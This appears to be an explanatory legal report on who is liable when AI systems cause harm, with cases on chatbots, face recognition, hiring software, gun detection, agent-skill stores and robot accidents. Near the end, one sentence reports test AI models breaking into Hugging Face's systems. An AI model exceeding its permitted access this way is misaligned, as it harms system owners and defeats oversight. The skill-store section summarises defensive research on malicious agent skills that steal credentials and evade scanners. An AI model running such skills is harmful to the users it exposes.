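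Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and the tribunal did not mention in its decision who built it. The conversation took place 19 days before ChatGPT came out, so the program may have been much simpler than today's chatbots. The tribunal's reasoning does not depend on the chatbot's type or builder, and would apply equally to a chatbot that an airline rents from a vendor.

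It is less clear how much care would have been enough. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, but the airline offered no evidence of testing. Negligence is not strict liability, so a company that had tested its chatbot on common questions and reviewed its conversations might have a defence. That defence would be hard to establish if the chatbot contradicted the company's own published policy. Other courts are free to disagree, because a small-claims decision does not bind them.

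### Rite Aid's face recognition

From 2012 to 2020, the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to spot people it suspected of earlier crimes in its stores. Employees uploaded pictures of suspects to a watchlist, which grew to tens of thousands of images, many blurry. When the system matched a customer to the list, staff received an alert on their phones. Rite Aid usually instructed them to approach the customer, ask the person to leave and call the police if the person refused.

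In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, sued Rite Aid over false matches by the facial recognition system in its stores. The FTC alleged that one picture set off more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 stores from New York to Seattle. A picture uploaded by staff in the Bronx set off over 1,000 alerts within months, 99 per cent of them in the Los Angeles area. The agency said that employees followed, searched and publicly accused innocent customers, and that false matches were more likely in stores in areas where Black or Asian residents were the largest group.

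Rite Aid had bought the technology from two vendors. The first stated in writing that it made no promises about accuracy and took no responsibility for misidentification. Such clauses normally protect the vendor, but this one also became evidence against Rite Aid because it showed that the company had been warned. Rite Aid allegedly still never asked whether anyone had tested the system's accuracy. It did not ask the second vendor either, although by then it knew about the false matches.

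Several of the alleged failures came mainly from how Rite Aid used the software. One vendor had warned that the system needed good photographs, but Rite Aid regularly ignored its own photo quality standards. Its staff training barely covered false matches, and it kept no proper record of how often they happened.

The FTC relied on its power to act against unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and its benefits do not outweigh that injury. Shoppers could hardly avoid a system that Rite Aid had told its employees not to reveal. The test concerns how a company treats consumers, so it applies even though someone else wrote the software.

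Rite Aid replied that it had run only a pilot in a limited number of stores and had stopped before the investigation began, according to VentureBeat's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition surveillance for five years*. The FTC counted hundreds of stores. The company settled, so no court decided which description was fairer or whether the allegations were true.

The proposed order banned Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for security. According to the FTC's announcement, the order also required the company to delete the pictures and any algorithms developed from them, and to tell third parties to do the same. These measures protect future shoppers but do not compensate anyone staff had already thrown out of a store.

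The FTC did not sue either vendor in this case. In December 2024 it acted against another face recognition vendor, IntelliVision, for claiming without adequate evidence that its software had no racial or gender bias. A vendor that promises nothing about accuracy therefore runs less risk of this kind of case than one that makes strong claims about it, even if its software is no better.

### Workday's hiring software

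In *Mobley v. Workday*, the only defendant is the vendor, Workday, which sells software that employers use to receive and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and employers rejected him every time. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. Another was for a job much like the one he was already doing for the same company as a contractor.

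In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Workday argued that it was a software vendor and that the federal laws against job discrimination did not cover it. Those laws define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer, and earlier decisions had treated outside companies as agents if an employer had delegated one of its traditional functions to them. Judge Rita Lin held that rejecting applicants is such a function, whether a person or a program does it.

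She also limited who counts as an agent. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort people by date of birth and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because its program plays no part in deciding whom to hire. An email provider that delivers the rejections is not an agent either.

At the hearing, Lin had asked about a vendor whose tool secretly rejects graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer accepted that the employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the employer did not know and the law did not cover the vendor, nobody would be liable. Lin held that agency liability exists to close this gap. She needed no new AI law, because Congress had already included agents in the definition of an employer.

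Lin dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally. She also held that Workday was not an employment agency, because he had not shown that it finds candidates for employers. The surviving claims are for disparate impact, where a practice that appears neutral disproportionately excludes a protected group. An employer's motive doesn't matter here, though the employer can defend a practice that the job requires.

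The court has made several rulings since then:

- In May 2025, Lin let the age claim proceed on behalf of a group of applicants. She reasoned that scoring and ranking people with Workday's system could be a single "unified policy", according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.
- In March 2026, she held that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, as HR Dive reported.
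- In June 2026, she allowed claims under California law, because the applicants said that Workday designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there.
- In July 2026, she refused to let Workday appeal immediately against the March ruling, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

In the June ruling, Lin also rejected Workday's argument that its liability as an agent under California law had to depend on its customers' liability. Lin held that a vendor is directly liable for its own part in the hiring process, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. An applicant could therefore win against the vendor without first winning against an employer.

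Employers are still liable for their own hiring, and Lin stressed that they cannot escape that liability by delegating the work. As with the early ruling in *Garcia*, none of this decides whether the allegations against Workday's tools are true.

Evidence about bias in Workday's tools will be difficult to get. The applicants asked for Workday's bias-testing data, but in May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler held that lawyer-client privilege protected it because Workday's lawyers had selected the data for the tests and used the results to give legal advice. The applicants also wanted data on everyone who had applied to Workday's customers, but Beeler found that Workday did not legally control that data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that some subpoenaed companies were telling the applicants to get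 the data from Workday. Workday did have to produce its own workforce reports, partly because it uses the same tools on its own applicants.

CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) advises employers to negotiate for access to their applicants' data and scores, the results of any bias testing, and clear duties for the vendor if someone sues. Vendors may resist sharing test results with customers, because doing so could destroy the privilege that protected Workday. An employer may then have to run its own tests, and an applicant's lawyer could later demand those results.

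### Gun detection in American schools

Gun-detection software can fail within seconds by raising a false alarm or missing a real weapon. In 2025, two American school districts each had one of these failures with software from Omnilert, a Virginia company whose product searches images from school security cameras for guns.

On October 20, 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice when AI software flagged his crumpled Doritos bag as a possible gun. Police officers arrived with weapons drawn, made him kneel and handcuffed him before they discovered the mistake.

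The principal told parents that the district's security staff had reviewed the alert and cancelled it after confirming there was no weapon. She had not realised this and reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called for support. Omnilert acknowledged the false alarm but said the process had worked as intended, because the software is supposed to pass suspicious images to people for checking. The district's superintendent also said the software had done what it was meant to do.

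This is a reasonable defence of the software, since a detector that almost never raised a false alarm would probably miss more guns. But it implies that the district had bought only the first stage of a safety system. The rest depended on people checking each image and telling everyone involved what they had found. The check worked in Baltimore County, but the result did not reach the principal in time. Districts that expect false alarms and vendors that design the alerts both have good reason to plan for such delays.

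On January 22, 2025, a 17-year-old student opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, killing 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante and wounding another student before killing himself. Omnilert's software did not raise an alarm. The school district said the gunman had been too far from the cameras for an accurate reading. Omnilert's chief executive denied that the software had failed to recognise the gun, saying the cameras had no clear view of it. According to the district, the software later reacted to the weapons of police officers who came to the school.

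Both the vendor and the district presented the failure as a known limit of the technology. Whether that would excuse Omnilert depends largely on what it told the district beforehand. If Omnilert explained how close and visible a gun had to be, it was up to the district to decide where to put its cameras and whether to accept the remaining blind spots. If Omnilert offered general protection against gunmen without explaining those limits, the company would be much harder to defend.

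In November 2024, the FTC filed a complaint against Evolv, which sells AI weapons scanners for building entrances. It alleged that Evolv had exaggerated what the scanners could detect, and that one had missed a seven-inch knife later used in a school stabbing. The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts, but an injured student would still need to sue for compensation.

State law makes it harder to recover money from a public school than from an airline. Tennessee generally caps damages against a local public body at $300,000 for each injured person, and a Maryland school board can claim immunity above $400,000. These limits don't protect a private vendor, so the vendor may be the more useful defendant. But anyone suing over a gun the system missed would have to prove that an alarm would have changed the outcome, which is difficult when a shooting lasts only seconds.

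### Why integrators struggle to know what they run

A business that builds another company's AI into its service can be liable for a system whose workings it cannot see. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) examines this problem in hiring, drawing on academic and policy literature and an analysis of how the EU AI Act, a Colorado law and a New York City law assign responsibility. The paper does not test any hiring systems, so it explains how problems can arise but not how common they are.

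Hiring software often combines parts from different companies. One program extracts information from CVs, another ranks the candidates, and the employer sets the minimum score for an interview. Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that each part may look unbiased on its own while the combination discriminates. The vendors may also use different definitions of fairness. For example, one program may ignore protected characteristics while another tries to equalise selection rates between groups.

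Small differences can add up across the stages of a selection process. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a process raises concern if one group's success rate is below 80 per cent of the most successful group's. Suppose a CV program passes 90 per cent of group A and 80 per cent of group B, so group B's rate is 89 per cent of group A's. A ranking program then selects 50 per cent of the remaining people in group A and 42 per cent of those in group B, a ratio of 84 per cent. Both stages meet the 80 per cent threshold, but the whole process falls below it, because 45 per cent of group A and 33.6 per cent of group B succeed overall, a ratio of about 75 per cent.

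Even after someone notices the disparity, its cause may be impossible to trace because each company sees only its own part of the system. Correcting it can be just as hard, because the employer is legally required to act but cannot change the vendor's model, while the vendor can change the model but not the employer's settings. Sharma and Molamohammadi conclude that no single party has both the information and the control needed to make the whole system fair.

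They go further and claim that no party could see enough to audit the whole system even if everyone cooperated. This seems too pessimistic. In the calculation above, the employer could find the disparity by comparing who applied with who got through, without knowing anything about either program. It would need enough applicants for a meaningful comparison and reliable information about their race, sex or age, which many employers lack. It might never learn the cause, but it could stop using the system.

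The law does not always encourage employers to check the tools they use. New York City makes employers solely responsible for annual bias audits of some hiring tools, and vendors can refuse to take part by citing trade secrets. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite research in which only 5 per cent of employers had posted audit reports. Some of the others may not have used a tool the law covers, but outsiders cannot easily tell which. A separate analysis of 116 audits found missing demographic data and unclear methods.

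Updates add to the difficulty. In Schnurr's example, a hiring vendor replaces the general-purpose model underneath its product with a newer version. The accuracy of the rankings may change significantly even though the employer's screen and settings look the same.

His example of the hospital with four linked systems shows how far the effects of one vendor's update can spread. The first system estimates a patient's risk of death or serious complications after surgery. The second uses that estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic. The third monitors patients on the ward for signs of deterioration. It requires stronger signs before raising an alarm for low-risk patients, to spare nurses constant false alarms. The fourth uses the third system's results to help allocate beds and plan discharges.

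Suppose the first vendor's update moves some elderly patients from high to low risk. The new classification may be correct on average. But the maker of the ward system chose its alarm thresholds using the old scores, so the system may now react too late when one of these patients deteriorates. The discharge system then receives a falsely reassuring result, and the hospital may send the patient home too early.

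The first vendor could show that its product had improved, and the others could show that they had changed nothing. Only the hospital is likely to know that all four systems are connected. Schnurr invented the example to test the EU AI Act and does not report a real case. Still, it shows why an integrator cannot rely on separate certificates for each part.

### When the vendor answers too, and what to ask it

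An integrator is usually responsible for how it uses an AI system, even if another company built it. Air Canada was liable because it gave customers information through the chatbot, and the FTC pursued Rite Aid because its staff acted on the alerts. An employer is responsible for how it chooses its workers, whatever tool it uses. In the EU, an integrator that rebrands or substantially modifies a high-risk system may also take on the developer's duties under Article 25 of the AI Act.

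A vendor is more likely to share responsibility if its system makes the decision, as Workday's allegedly does, or if it misleads buyers about what the system can do. It can also be liable if a defect in its product injures someone. The vendor of a general tool has a better defence when the integrator alone chose the harmful use, as when an employer uses a spreadsheet to screen out job applicants. General-purpose chatbots fall in between, because they can rank applicants on request even if their makers never offered them for that purpose.

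The integrators could have prevented or limited several of these failures by asking better questions, but they also had work they could not leave to a vendor.

| Integrator | What it could ask the vendor for | What it has to do itself |
|---|---|---|
| Airline with a chatbot | A way to test answers before customers see them, and records of conversations | Keep the answers consistent with its own policies |
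| Shop with face recognition | Accuracy tests on pictures like those it will use | Use good pictures, train staff and count false matches |
| Employer with screening software | Bias-test results, its applicants' scores and help if someone sues | Compare success rates between groups |
| School with gun detection | The distance, lighting and camera angle that the software needs | Make sure that news of a cancelled alert reaches everyone who saw the alert |
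| Hospital with linked systems | Notice of updates and time to try them out | Test the systems together |

A small business may get no answers, since many vendors offer it only a standard contract, but a refusal is still useful information. Rite Aid's first vendor had effectively told it not to rely on the system's accuracy. A careful company would then have run its own tests, found another vendor or decided not to confront customers based on an alert. An integrator that asks nothing is worse off, because it will have no evidence that it took care.

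In the running case, the rental firm built the voice assistant on a rented model. If the assistant told the child to come closer, the firm could not expect a court to accept that the assistant was responsible for its own words. Under the reasoning in *Moffatt*, the firm would be as responsible for those words as for a sign it had put up, although a Canadian tribunal's decision does not bind a court in the EU. The model's supplier has no strong claim to hosting immunity, but it may still not be liable, because it supplied a general tool and, as far as anyone knows, nobody had asked it to decide how close children could safely stand. The family would have a better claim against the supplier if the supplier had advertised the model as safe for directing people around moving machines.

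## Checking a system before admitting it and supervising it afterwards

Venues must take care in choosing their contractors, and the EU AI Act will require deployers to oversee some high-risk systems, but neither duty specifies much about what to check. Trade fairs and online stores have therefore had to work that out themselves. An inspector at a fair can watch each robot move, but a store with tens of thousands of agent skills has to leave most of the checking to software, which raises many false alarms.

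### A trade fair's robot rules

The GSMA, which represents mobile network operators, runs the MWC technology fairs. GSMA's *Robotics*, a set of rules for the 2026 fair in Doha, requires exhibitors to get approval in advance for any robot or automated machine. For a robot that interacts with people, the exhibitor has to submit:

- a description of the activity and of how visitors will take part
- a plan of the stand that shows where the robot will be
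- a certificate of compliance with EU rules (the CE mark), or another safety justification
- technical safety documents, covering things like sensors and the emergency stop
- a risk assessment that explains how the exhibitor will control each hazard

The fair's health and safety team then inspects the robot on site.

Doha is outside the EU, but the rules require these robots to comply with European safety directives. An organiser can therefore use its contract with exhibitors to impose a standard that local law may not require. The organiser can still admit a prototype without a CE mark if the exhibitor offers other evidence, such as American certification or internal test results. Internal test results are weaker evidence because the organiser has only the exhibitor's word for them, but it can demand extra safeguards in return for accepting them.

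A trained operator who knows the controls and emergency procedures must be present at all times. If the robot was not built or certified for safe contact with people, as is the case with many industrial arms, the exhibitor must also put up a fixed barrier strong enough to make contact impossible while the machine is running. Ropes and poles are not enough, so a cordon like the one in Shaanxi, which left a child within reach of a dancing robot, would not meet this requirement.

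Every robot has to stay on its stand. The organisers may shut down one that strays, and after repeated breaches they can suspend the company's passes or cut off the stand's electricity. Cutting the power would stop an industrial arm that runs on mains electricity, but a humanoid runs on a battery and would keep walking. The inspector should therefore press the humanoid's emergency stop to check that it works, rather than rely on the documents alone.

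### What the fair's rules leave out

Humanoid robots do not fit neatly into the GSMA's two categories, because the same robot may shake hands in the morning and perform spinning kicks in the afternoon. If the organisers treat it as interactive, it needs an operator but no barrier, and the rules set no minimum distance. The robot that kicked the girl in Xiangyang had an operator. Classifying each routine instead of each robot would be safer. Visitors could then shake a robot's hand but would have to stand behind a barrier while it danced.

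The rules also don't cover software updates, which could change a robot after its inspection. An organiser can address this with little effort by recording the version number at the inspection, having the exhibitor turn off automatic updates, and reinspecting the robot after any urgent fix.

The rules also do not cover what a robot says. Before the venue opens, an inspector could ask the robot awkward questions and check that the operator can mute it. This would not catch every problem, since a language model may answer the same question differently the next time.

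Other rules for exhibitors are less specific. Shoptalk's *Exhibitor Display Rules & Regulations*, for a retail fair in March 2026, confines demonstrations to the exhibitor's own space to keep the aisles clear. A robot could stay within that space and still hit someone who had stepped onto the stand. In Doha, GSMA uses its *Exhibitor Health & Safety Declaration* to ask companies with ready-built stands or meeting rooms to confirm that they have assessed the risks, trained their staff and taken out suitable insurance. The declaration at least makes the exhibitor think about the risks, but its reliability depends on the company that signs it.

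The GSMA's *Stand Build Rules & Regulations*, an older document, lets the organiser measure the radio signals from any equipment and shut it down if it causes interference, even if the equipment has a CE mark. An organiser could likewise measure how far a robot's arms and legs reach rather than rely on a certificate.

### How an online store checks a skill

ClawHub, the registry of skills for the AI agent OpenClaw, uses several programs, called scanners, to examine skills automatically. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) describe the process in *ClawHub Security Signals*. They work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners.

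After a developer uploads a skill or links to it, one scanner searches the files for suspicious patterns, such as code that reads passwords. VirusTotal, an online service, checks the files with about 70 antivirus engines and similar tools. NVIDIA's SkillSpector reads the skill's instructions and looks for risks such as excessive permissions. A language model then uses all the results to label the skill clean, suspicious or malicious.

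At the end of May 2026, ClawHub's labels covered 67,453 skills, of which 206 were labelled malicious and 25,504, more than a third, suspicious. Its three scanners rarely agreed. Of the skills flagged by at least one scanner, 81.9 per cent were flagged by only one, and only 0.69 per cent of the whole collection was flagged by all three. This is partly because the scanners look for different things. VirusTotal flagged 73 per cent of the skills labelled malicious, while SkillSpector, which looks for risky instructions and permissions, flagged 7 per cent. Koc and colleagues conclude that a store should not rely on a single scanner. That seems right, but the store still has to decide what to do about skills that only one scanner flags.

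Stores also differ in what they assess. *Inside the Skill Market* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, June 2026) compared four stores, looking only at software engineering skills. SkillHub scored skills for security and for qualities such as usefulness and clarity. SkillNet rated safety as good, average or poor, but no skill in the study was rated poor, so the rating gave users little warning. SkillsMP published no ratings.

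Outsiders can find it hard to learn how a store checks skills. SkillsMP scans skills when someone installs them, according to its own documentation, cited in *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026), but *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) lists it as having no scanner. Accounts of ClawHub conflict too. Koc and colleagues describe checks before publication, but Pandey and colleagues found no documented requirement for a review at that stage. A business that depends on a store should ask what it checks and when.

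### How many skills are dangerous

The proportion of agent skills found to be dangerous depends heavily on what counts as dangerous. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected skills from two stores in December 2025 and examined 31,132 of them using fixed rules and language models. They found at least one vulnerability in 26.1 per cent. Their definition of a vulnerability included careless programming and risky features, such as access to more files than a skill needs, as well as deliberate attacks. Only 5.2 per cent of the skills had features that they thought strongly suggested bad intent.

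Compared with human judgments, 86.7 per cent of the method's warnings were correct, and the method caught 82.5 per cent of the vulnerable skills. The study had to leave out more than 7,000 skills whose files had disappeared. If stores or developers had removed the worst ones, the true rate of vulnerable skills was higher than the study reported.

In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for skills that actually attack their users. They collected 98,380 skills from the same two stores in January 2026 and used an automated search to pick out 4,287 suspects. They ran each suspect on an isolated system, with fake passwords as bait, and recorded what it did. Two researchers then examined the 762 that behaved suspiciously and confirmed by hand that 157 were malicious, or about one in 630 of the original collection. One publisher was behind 85 of the malicious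 skills. The stores had removed 147 by the time the researchers submitted their paper, and later removed the rest.

The real number of malicious skills could be higher or lower than 157. Each test run lasted at most 60 seconds, and a review of 413 unconfirmed suspects found that 93 per cent contained triggers the test had not set off. The researchers also did not run the roughly 94,000 skills that had passed the first search. But when Yang and colleagues rechecked the 157, they agreed that 95 were malicious and classed the others as harmless, risky or unclear. If specialists disagree this much, a store that removes every reported skill will sometimes remove a legitimate one.

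A skill can do harm without being malicious. Pandey and colleagues examined 6,309 skills in the summer of 2026 and found signs that half could run commands on the user's computer. Only 5.4 per cent looked malicious or suspicious, and the largest group of these were hacking tools that can also be used for legitimate security tests. Four in five of the skills whose access created the greatest risk showed no sign of bad intent.

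The scanners in these studies mostly look for threats to computers and data, such as password theft, so they would probably not flag a well-meant skill that makes a robot swing its arm too fast.

### Why most alarms can be false

When malicious skills are rare, most of the skills that even a very accurate scanner flags can be harmless. Suppose a store has 98,380 skills, of which 157 are malicious, and its scanner catches 95 per cent of the malicious skills and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the harmless ones. It would flag about 149 malicious skills and 1,964 harmless ones.

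| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 149 | 8 | 157 |
| Harmless | 1,964 | 96,259 | 98,223 |
| Total | 2,113 | 96,267 | 98,380 |

The scanner raises 2,113 alarms, of which only 149, about 7 per cent, are correct. Most are false because the scanner wrongly flags 2 per cent of a very large number of harmless skills. The alarms are still useful, since a flagged skill is more than 40 times as likely to be malicious as one picked at random. A skill that passes has about a one in 12,000 chance of being malicious. But if the store automatically removed every flagged skill, it would remove about 13 harmless ones for each malicious one.

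Real scanners do worse than this. Yang and colleagues tested six of them on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. The best one used by stores missed 4.9 per cent of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 17.8 per cent of the harmless ones. At those rates, the imaginary store would get about 17,600 alarms, and fewer than 1 per cent would be for malicious skills. That may be too pessimistic, because earlier researchers had mistaken some of the harmless skills in the test for malicious ones. ClawHub's own rule-based scanner raised no false alarms in the test but caught only 7.4 per cent of the malicious skills.

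Many false alarms come from scanners that flag a sensitive action without checking its purpose. For example, one scanner flagged a skill that makes phone calls for its user because the skill sent an access key to the phone service. That service had issued the key and needed it to identify the customer.

Checking a flagged skill against the software project it came from can clear up many cases. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, found that the scanners used by two marketplaces flagged from 3.8 to 41.9 per cent of skills. They then used a language model to compare each of 2,887 skills that two other scanning tools had both flagged with its project. Only 15, or 0.52 per cent, still looked suspicious. However, the model read only a few files from each project, and an attacker could build a harmless-looking project around a malicious skill. Human reviewers checked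 only 18 projects and considered them all harmless.

*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) is more favourable about scanners' alarms but more critical of what they miss. Two people with experience in software security judged 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the scanners' results. Depending on the scanner, 51 to 75 per cent of its flags were right, but it caught only 22 to 61 per cent of the skills that deserved a flag. These percentages are not comparable with the 0.52 per cent, because Xiong and Zhang counted a flag as right if the skill had a problem that a person ought to review, even if the skill was not malicious. The results also apply only to a pool of 276 skills whose files they could match exactly.

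A store should therefore treat an alarm as a reason for a person to review the skill. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, recommend blocking skills with critical warnings until that review is done. They work for Snyk, a security company that makes a scanner, but the advice is sensible even for stores that use a competitor's scanner. At 15 minutes each, the 2,113 alarms in the example would take one person about 13 weeks to review. The project check by Holzbauer and colleagues cost about one US cent per skill, so a store could use it to decide which alarms to review first.

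### Supervision after admission

A skill can change after it passes its checks. Many skills rely on other software, and Pandey and colleagues found that 99 per cent of those that declared such software left the version of at least one component open. If somebody changes that component, the skill may behave differently even if its author changes nothing. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn about skills that fetch instructions from a website each time they run, because whoever controls the website can change the instructions after the review.

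Some stores send users to the developer's project page instead of hosting the skills themselves. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills that depended on seven abandoned projects whose addresses a stranger could have taken over. ClawHub avoids much of this risk by distributing its own copies. A store can also rescan a skill whenever it changes, and show users when it last checked the skill and which version it checked.

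Hosts cannot rely much on customers to catch problems. On ClawHub, 78 per cent of skills had neither a star nor a comment when Xiong and Zhang checked in June 2026. The number of skills had also almost doubled in three months, so a review team of the same size would have had about half as much time for each.

Stores act on reports, but not always quickly. All 157 skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues reported were eventually removed. But when Snyk published its report in February 2026, eight of the 76 malicious skills it had confirmed were still on ClawHub. When the store withdraws a skill, it should also warn the customers it can reach, because otherwise a rental firm could keep using the skill for months.

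### Whether checking makes a host liable

Under American law, a host that inspects a robot and misses a fault may be worse off than if it had never looked. Under §§ 323 and 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, someone who takes on a task that protects other people must do it with reasonable care, even if they had no duty to take it on. But a host that checks carelessly is liable for an injury only if the check increased the danger, someone relied on it, or the host had taken over a duty that another company owed to the injured person.

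Suppose a fair's inspector misses a robot's broken emergency stop. If the exhibitor would have shown the robot without an inspection, the inspection has not made anyone less safe. But if the exhibitor skipped its own test because the fair had promised to do one, the fair has a much weaker defence.

A host's claims about its checks can expose it to more liability than the checks themselves. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman slipped in a new pair of shoes that *Good Housekeeping* magazine had endorsed with its seal, and a California appeals court allowed her to sue the publisher for negligent misrepresentation. In England, the Court of Appeal held in *Perrett v Collins* (1998) that an inspector who had certified a home-built aircraft as fit to fly owed a duty of care to a passenger injured when it crashed. A store would therefore be wiser to write "two scanners found no known malware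 on May 3" than to call a system "safe".

American online stores have extra protection from Section 230. In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), a woman's former boyfriend had posted fake profiles of her with nude photographs. A Yahoo employee promised to have them removed, but the company left them up for some time. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred her claim that Yahoo had carried out a voluntary task carelessly, but not a claim based on the promise itself. A store that scans skills without promising anything to a particular person is therefore fairly safe from a claim that it scanned them carelessly.

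In the EU, Article 7 of the Digital Services Act protects hosts that run voluntary checks, provided they act diligently and in good faith. It does not excuse a store that ignores what it finds, such as an employee's confirmation that a skill steals passwords.

It is harder to say whether an alarm that nobody reviewed gives a host knowledge. The Court of Justice said in *L'Oréal v eBay* that a vague or poorly supported notice does not automatically do so, though courts should take it into account. A warning from a scanner whose warnings are right 7 per cent of the time would probably not be enough by itself either. But a store that collected thousands of warnings and never read any of them would find it hard to show that it had investigated diligently.

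Article 7 covers only online intermediaries, so it does not help a fair or museum. The Court of Justice took a reasonable approach to physical products in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), which concerned a certification body that had audited a French manufacturer that used industrial silicone in its breast implants. The court held that the body had no general duty to examine the implants or make surprise visits, but had to take all necessary steps once there was evidence that the implants might not meet the requirements. National law decided whether patients could claim compensation. Ordinary hosts do not have a certification body's official role, but they could likewise make a limited check at the start and respond seriously to any warning sign.

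Not knowing about a danger helps some hosts much more than others:

| Host | When ignorance helps | When it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Online store in the EU | Nobody has told it about an illegal skill, and nothing made the illegality obvious | It has received a clear notice or confirmed the problem itself |
| Online store in the US | Section 230 often protects it whether it knows or not | It broke a specific promise, or the claim concerns its own product |
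| Venue or organiser | Reasonable care would not have revealed the fault, such as an error deep in the software | Anyone could have seen the danger, such as children within reach of the robot |
| Importer or manufacturer | Rarely, because liability for defects does not depend on carelessness | The product was defective and injured someone |

Refusing to check a system is therefore a poor strategy for a venue, as it is for an integrator. An online store has more reason to hesitate, but it can keep the extra risk from checking small by describing its checks accurately and acting on what it finds.

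### A checklist for the hired robot

In the running case, the skill store's scanner would probably have missed the problem, because a swinging arm does not look like an attack on a computer. A full rehearsal in an empty hall might well have revealed it. The organiser should make sure the following steps happen, although the rental firm will have to do some of the work.

| When | What to do |
|---|---|
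| Before the show | Get the risk assessment, the operator's training record and a list of everything the rental firm has added to the robot |
| | Run the whole routine with nobody near, and measure how far the arms and legs reach |
| | Press the emergency stop in the middle of a fast movement |
| | Put up a solid barrier well beyond the robot's reach, allowing for how far it could travel before it stops |
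| | Ask the voice assistant whether it is safe to come closer |
| | Write down the software versions and turn off automatic updates |
| During the show | Have a second person watch the children and give that person the power to stop the robot |
| | Stop if the robot leaves its planned path or says something unsafe, and keep visitors away until someone has found the cause |
| | Repeat the rehearsal after any change to the software or the routine |
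| After the show | Record faults and near misses, even if nobody was hurt |
| | Report them to the rental firm, and ask it to tell the manufacturer and the skill store |
| | Before the next booking, check whether the store has changed or withdrawn the skill |

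## After an accident: evidence, indemnities and insurance

Evidence about a robot accident can disappear within days, long before anyone has settled who is liable, so the people involved should save the records first. Once a court or a settlement has fixed the damages, the companies usually divide them through indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses, and through insurance. An indemnity is worth little if the company that gave it has no money. Insurance can also fall short, because since January 2026 American insurers have had standard wording that removes cover for injuries arising from generative AI, meaning AI that creates text, images or other content.

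### What to do first

Once somebody has stopped the machine and helped the injured person, the steps are roughly these:

1. Keep the robot as it is. Disconnect it from the internet so that an update cannot replace its software, and photograph the version number. Ask the manufacturer how to copy the logs before anyone restarts it, because switching it off may erase some data.
2. Save the video. Ask the venue to keep its security recordings, and ask visitors for copies of what they filmed.
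3. List everyone involved, from the landlord to the author of each agent skill, and ask each of them in writing to keep their records.
4. Notify insurers, and any authority that requires a report.
5. Choose whom to claim against, once the records show what probably happened.

The records matter because the same blow can have several causes. Yoav Levy, whose company Upstream monitors connected vehicles and is expanding into robots, told Hinton (2026), in *When A Hacked Robot Breaks Something, Which Policy Pays?*, that hacked, faulty and wrongly configured robots can all do the same damage. Each cause may involve a different company and insurance policy. Levy has an interest in this argument because he sells monitoring, but it fits the running case, where a wrong setting would point to the rental firm rather than the manufacturer.

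The operator's commands are particularly important evidence. According to the law firm Hill Dickinson's *Humanoid robots and the law* (2026), people still operate most humanoids remotely. If the log contains a command just before the arm swung, the operator probably made a mistake; otherwise, the software is the most likely cause.

| Evidence | Who usually holds it | How it can disappear |
|---|---|---|
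| Security video | Shopping centre | The system records over it |
| Visitors' video | Visitors | Nobody takes their names |
| Movement and fault logs | Manufacturer, and sometimes the rental firm | The robot runs out of storage or restarts |
| Operator's commands and training record | Rental firm | Nobody saves the commands |
| Software version | Rental firm and manufacturer | An update replaces it |
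| The agent skill as installed | Rental firm, skill store and author | The author uploads a new version |
| What the voice assistant heard and said | Rental firm and model supplier | The supplier deletes it after a set period |
| Risk assessment, contracts and insurance policies | Organiser and rental firm | These seldom disappear, but their owners may refuse to share them |

The family holds almost none of this, so its lawyer should ask for it on the day of the accident if possible. In the EU, people have a right to a copy of video that shows them, and parents can ask on a child's behalf. Whoever runs the cameras normally has a month to answer. But data protection authorities recommend deleting most security footage after a few days, so the family should also ask the centre to keep the recording for a legal claim.

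Machine logs are harder to get, even for a large company. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI, asked for a full log of what the models had done. OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS, a Washington think tank, published *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). A host can avoid this problem if its hire contract requires a copy of the logs within a day or two of any accident.

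The EU's new disclosure rules for defective products help only after the family has sued. Some national courts can act sooner. A French judge, for example, can order measures to preserve evidence before a lawsuit begins. In the United States, a company that can reasonably expect a lawsuit must keep the relevant records, and a court can penalise it for destroying them.

### Insurers, authorities and defendants

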